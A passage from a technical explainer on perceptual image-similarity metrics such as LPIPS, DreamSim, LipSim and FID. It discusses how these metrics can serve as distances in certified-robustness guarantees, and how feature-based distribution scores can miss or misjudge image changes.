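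*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) concerns programs that generate a view of a scene from a new position. It reports that slight differences in viewing angle or camera settings, such as a new camera would introduce, often make the scores from LPIPS, SSIM and the peak signal-to-noise ratio inconsistent with human judgement. DreamSim has done better, but a preliminary assessment found that it is more sensitive to flaws in prominent objects than to flaws in the background, which would matter for a distant pedestrian.

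A harder problem is that people do not have a single sense of similarity. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a red circle is more like a red square if colour matters, and more like a blue circle if shape matters. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) addresses this with one million human judgements of 25,000 image triplets, and a metric that takes a written description of the aspect to compare. It reports that even the strongest current vision-language models often disagree with people about a specified aspect, and that its own metric narrows the gap considerably.

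People's judgements also differ. *CLPIPS* (2026) concludes that perceptual metrics still don't fully match particular users' judgements on particular tasks, and adjusts LPIPS using people's own rankings of generated images.

The kind of similarity that matters for a certificate depends on the label. A distance for pedestrian detection should be small when the weather changes and large when a person is removed. Weather classification needs the opposite, so a general-purpose perceptual metric cannot suit both tasks.

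### What remains of the guarantee

A learned ground distance does not invalidate the mathematics. Let φ(x) be the list of features that a fixed network computes for image x, and define

d_φ(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

A model can add Gaussian noise to φ(x) and classify the result without using the original pixels. The smoothing proof still works because the total variation between two distributions of noisy features depends only on the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′). If each image keeps its label, accuracy falls by at most ψ(ρ) for every distribution within a Wasserstein distance of ρ under d_φ. This bound holds even if φ is a poor model of human vision, though φ determines which pictures the Wasserstein ball contains.

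Any image is a sum of waves, and its Fourier transform gives the strength and position of each wave. A simple φ keeps only the strengths. Moving the stripes by one pixel, with wrapping at the edges, changes the positions of the waves but not their strengths, so d_φ is 0. Replacing the stripes with grey removes all the waves that form them, and d_φ is 27.7. Unlike Euclidean distance, d_φ therefore separates the two changes.

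But turning a picture upside down also leaves every strength unchanged. If a 9 is a 6 turned upside down, the distance between them is 0. A model that uses only φ gives the same answers for both digits. Its guarantee is still valid, but it is less accurate on the original data. For a model that uses the pixels directly, even a ball of radius 0 under d_φ contains distributions in which the model may be wrong on every image, so without further assumptions the only guarantee is vacuous.

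A network that has learned φ from data can have similar blind spots. They are harder to find, but the network's training set suggests where to look. Zhang and colleagues collected judgements on patches of 64 × 64 pixels, partly to reduce the influence of what the pictures show. Judgements of blurred or noisy patches contain little information about whether a face still looks similar after its expression changes.

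Learned distances can also be too large. According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), earlier work has shown that perceptual metrics are extremely brittle, even under changes that people cannot see. Suppose the noise on the features has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker finds invisible changes that move every image's features by 3. The certificate then guarantees only that accuracy will fall by no more than 87 percentage points. This bound is valid but too weak to be of much use, even though the developer would expect a perceptual distance to ignore such changes.

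### Perceptual metrics with proved bounds

A Lipschitz bound on φ can rule out such jumps. If φ is 1-Lipschitz with respect to Euclidean distance, the distance between two images' features is never greater than the distance between their pixels. So if two distributions of images have a W₁ distance of 0.1 under Euclidean distance, their W₁ distance under d_φ is at most 0.1.

*LipSim* (2023) used this idea to build the first perceptual metric with provable guarantees. It showed that small adversarial changes could fool DreamSim. It then trained a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate DreamSim's features, projected the network's outputs into a ball of radius 1 and compared them by angle.

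The guarantee is that a small enough change to a reference image won't change which of two pictures is closer to it under the metric. For a plain feature distance, suppose the reference is 0.5 from picture A and 0.8 from picture B. If an attacker moves the reference by less than 0.15 in Euclidean distance, each distance changes by less than 0.15, so A remains closer. LipSim's own bounds give the same kind of guarantee for distances based on angles. They don't prove that a person would choose the same picture as the metric.

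A 1-Lipschitz φ can shrink pixel distances but cannot enlarge them, so it can bring the moved stripes close to the originals but cannot place the street scene without its pedestrian more than 1.64 from the original. It can still rank removing the pedestrian as a larger change than the slight brightening if it shrinks the brightening's distance to well below 1.64.

The limit also makes the metric agree less with human judgments. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models* finds that LipSim and R-LPIPS, an earlier metric without a proof of robustness, lose so much performance on unaltered images that their practical value is doubtful. The paper instead starts from adversarially trained versions of CLIP. After further training on human comparisons, one of these performs about as well as DreamSim and also resists attacks.

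That resistance was found in experiments. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, points out that tests on known cases give no guarantee about untested changes. For now, a developer has to choose between a metric with a proved bound and one that matches human judgement more closely.

### Scores for whole sets of images

Researchers who evaluate image generators already compare distributions of learned features. The most common score is the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). It computes features with Inception-v3, a network that learned to classify photographs, fits a Gaussian to each set of features and takes the squared W₂ distance between the two Gaussians. In one dimension, this is

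(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

For darkness in shift A, the means are 1 and 5 and the standard deviations are 3 and 5, so the Gaussian formula gives a squared W₂ distance of (5 − 1)² + (5 − 3)² = 20. The true value is 40. The formula never exceeds the true value but can understate a shift, so a developer should not use it as the radius of a certificate.

The Fréchet distance can even be zero for two different distributions. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) gives an example with two sets of points. One set contains the corners of a pentagon of radius 1, and the other contains the corners and centre of a slightly larger, rotated pentagon. Both sets have the same mean and sample covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0, but their W₁ distance is 0.72.

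Precision and recall, two other scores, also treat the two sets as identical. Precision is computed by drawing a ball around each real image in feature space, reaching to one of its nearest neighbours, and taking the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated images. In high dimensions, the balls around real images can be large enough to include images that do not resemble any real one.

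Vashist and colleagues compressed 5,000 photographs from the web with an image generator's encoder, added noise to the compressed versions and decoded them. As the noise increased, the pictures became visibly distorted, but precision and recall both stayed at 1.00. A score based on the average distance to the nearest image in the other set rose steadily, by about 11%.

Another experiment changed only how common each class was. A group of 100 classes out of 1,000 grew from 10% to 90% of the images, which is a total variation of 0.8 between the class frequencies. Recall rose from 0.711 to 0.740, although it should fall as the other 900 classes become rare. FID rose from 0.76 to 26.64, but it also depends on the number of images. In a related test with only real images in their usual proportions, FID was 0.85 for 50,000 images and 4.13 for 10,000.

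*APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on six collections of images, including everyday photographs, chest X-rays and satellite pictures. The test applied six kinds of degradation, such as blur, noise and compression, at five strengths each. A score counted as detecting a degradation if its value exceeded 95% of the values it gave to random pairs of subsets from the same undamaged collection.

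| Features | Method of comparison | Degradations detected |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Sliced Wasserstein | 96.7% |
| CLIP | Maximum mean discrepancy | 96.7% |
| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | Sliced Wasserstein | 93.3% |
| DINOv2 | Maximum mean discrepancy | 93.3% |
| Inception-v3 | Maximum mean discrepancy | 89.4% |
| Inception-v3 | Fréchet (FID) | 87.2% |
| AlexNet | LPIPS | 66.7% |
| Wavelets, a fixed mathematical description | Fréchet | 56.7% |

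For CLIP and DINOv2, the detection rate depended on which features were used but not on which of the two distances was used. This suggests that the choice of features can matter more than the choice between a Wasserstein distance and another measure.

Detecting a change is also different from judging how serious it is. LPIPS detected only two thirds of the degradations, probably because it is designed to compare a picture with an altered copy, and differences between unrelated pictures hide the damage. But when Gallegati and colleagues asked people to rate degraded pictures, LPIPS matched the ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.92. FID reached 0.85 on the same pictures but only 0.37 on pictures from ten image generators, while DINOv2 features with sliced Wasserstein distance reached 0.71. A constant score is therefore not evidence that the images have stayed the same, and a developer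 who monitors incoming images with one of these scores needs to test it on the kinds of change they expect.

### The same problem in text

Zhang and colleagues mention edit distance as a standard way to compare text files. It counts how many characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Changing "The brakes are not safe" to "The brakes are now safe" takes one replacement and reverses the meaning. Changing the original sentence to "Do not trust the brakes" takes many more edits but leaves the meaning almost the same.

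A distance between learned sentence features may rank these changes better, but it can have the same blind spots and jumps as a distance between image features. A transformation distance for text would count replacements from a fixed list of synonyms. It would be finite for "The brakes are not secure" if the list paired "safe" with "secure", and infinite for "Do not trust the brakes".
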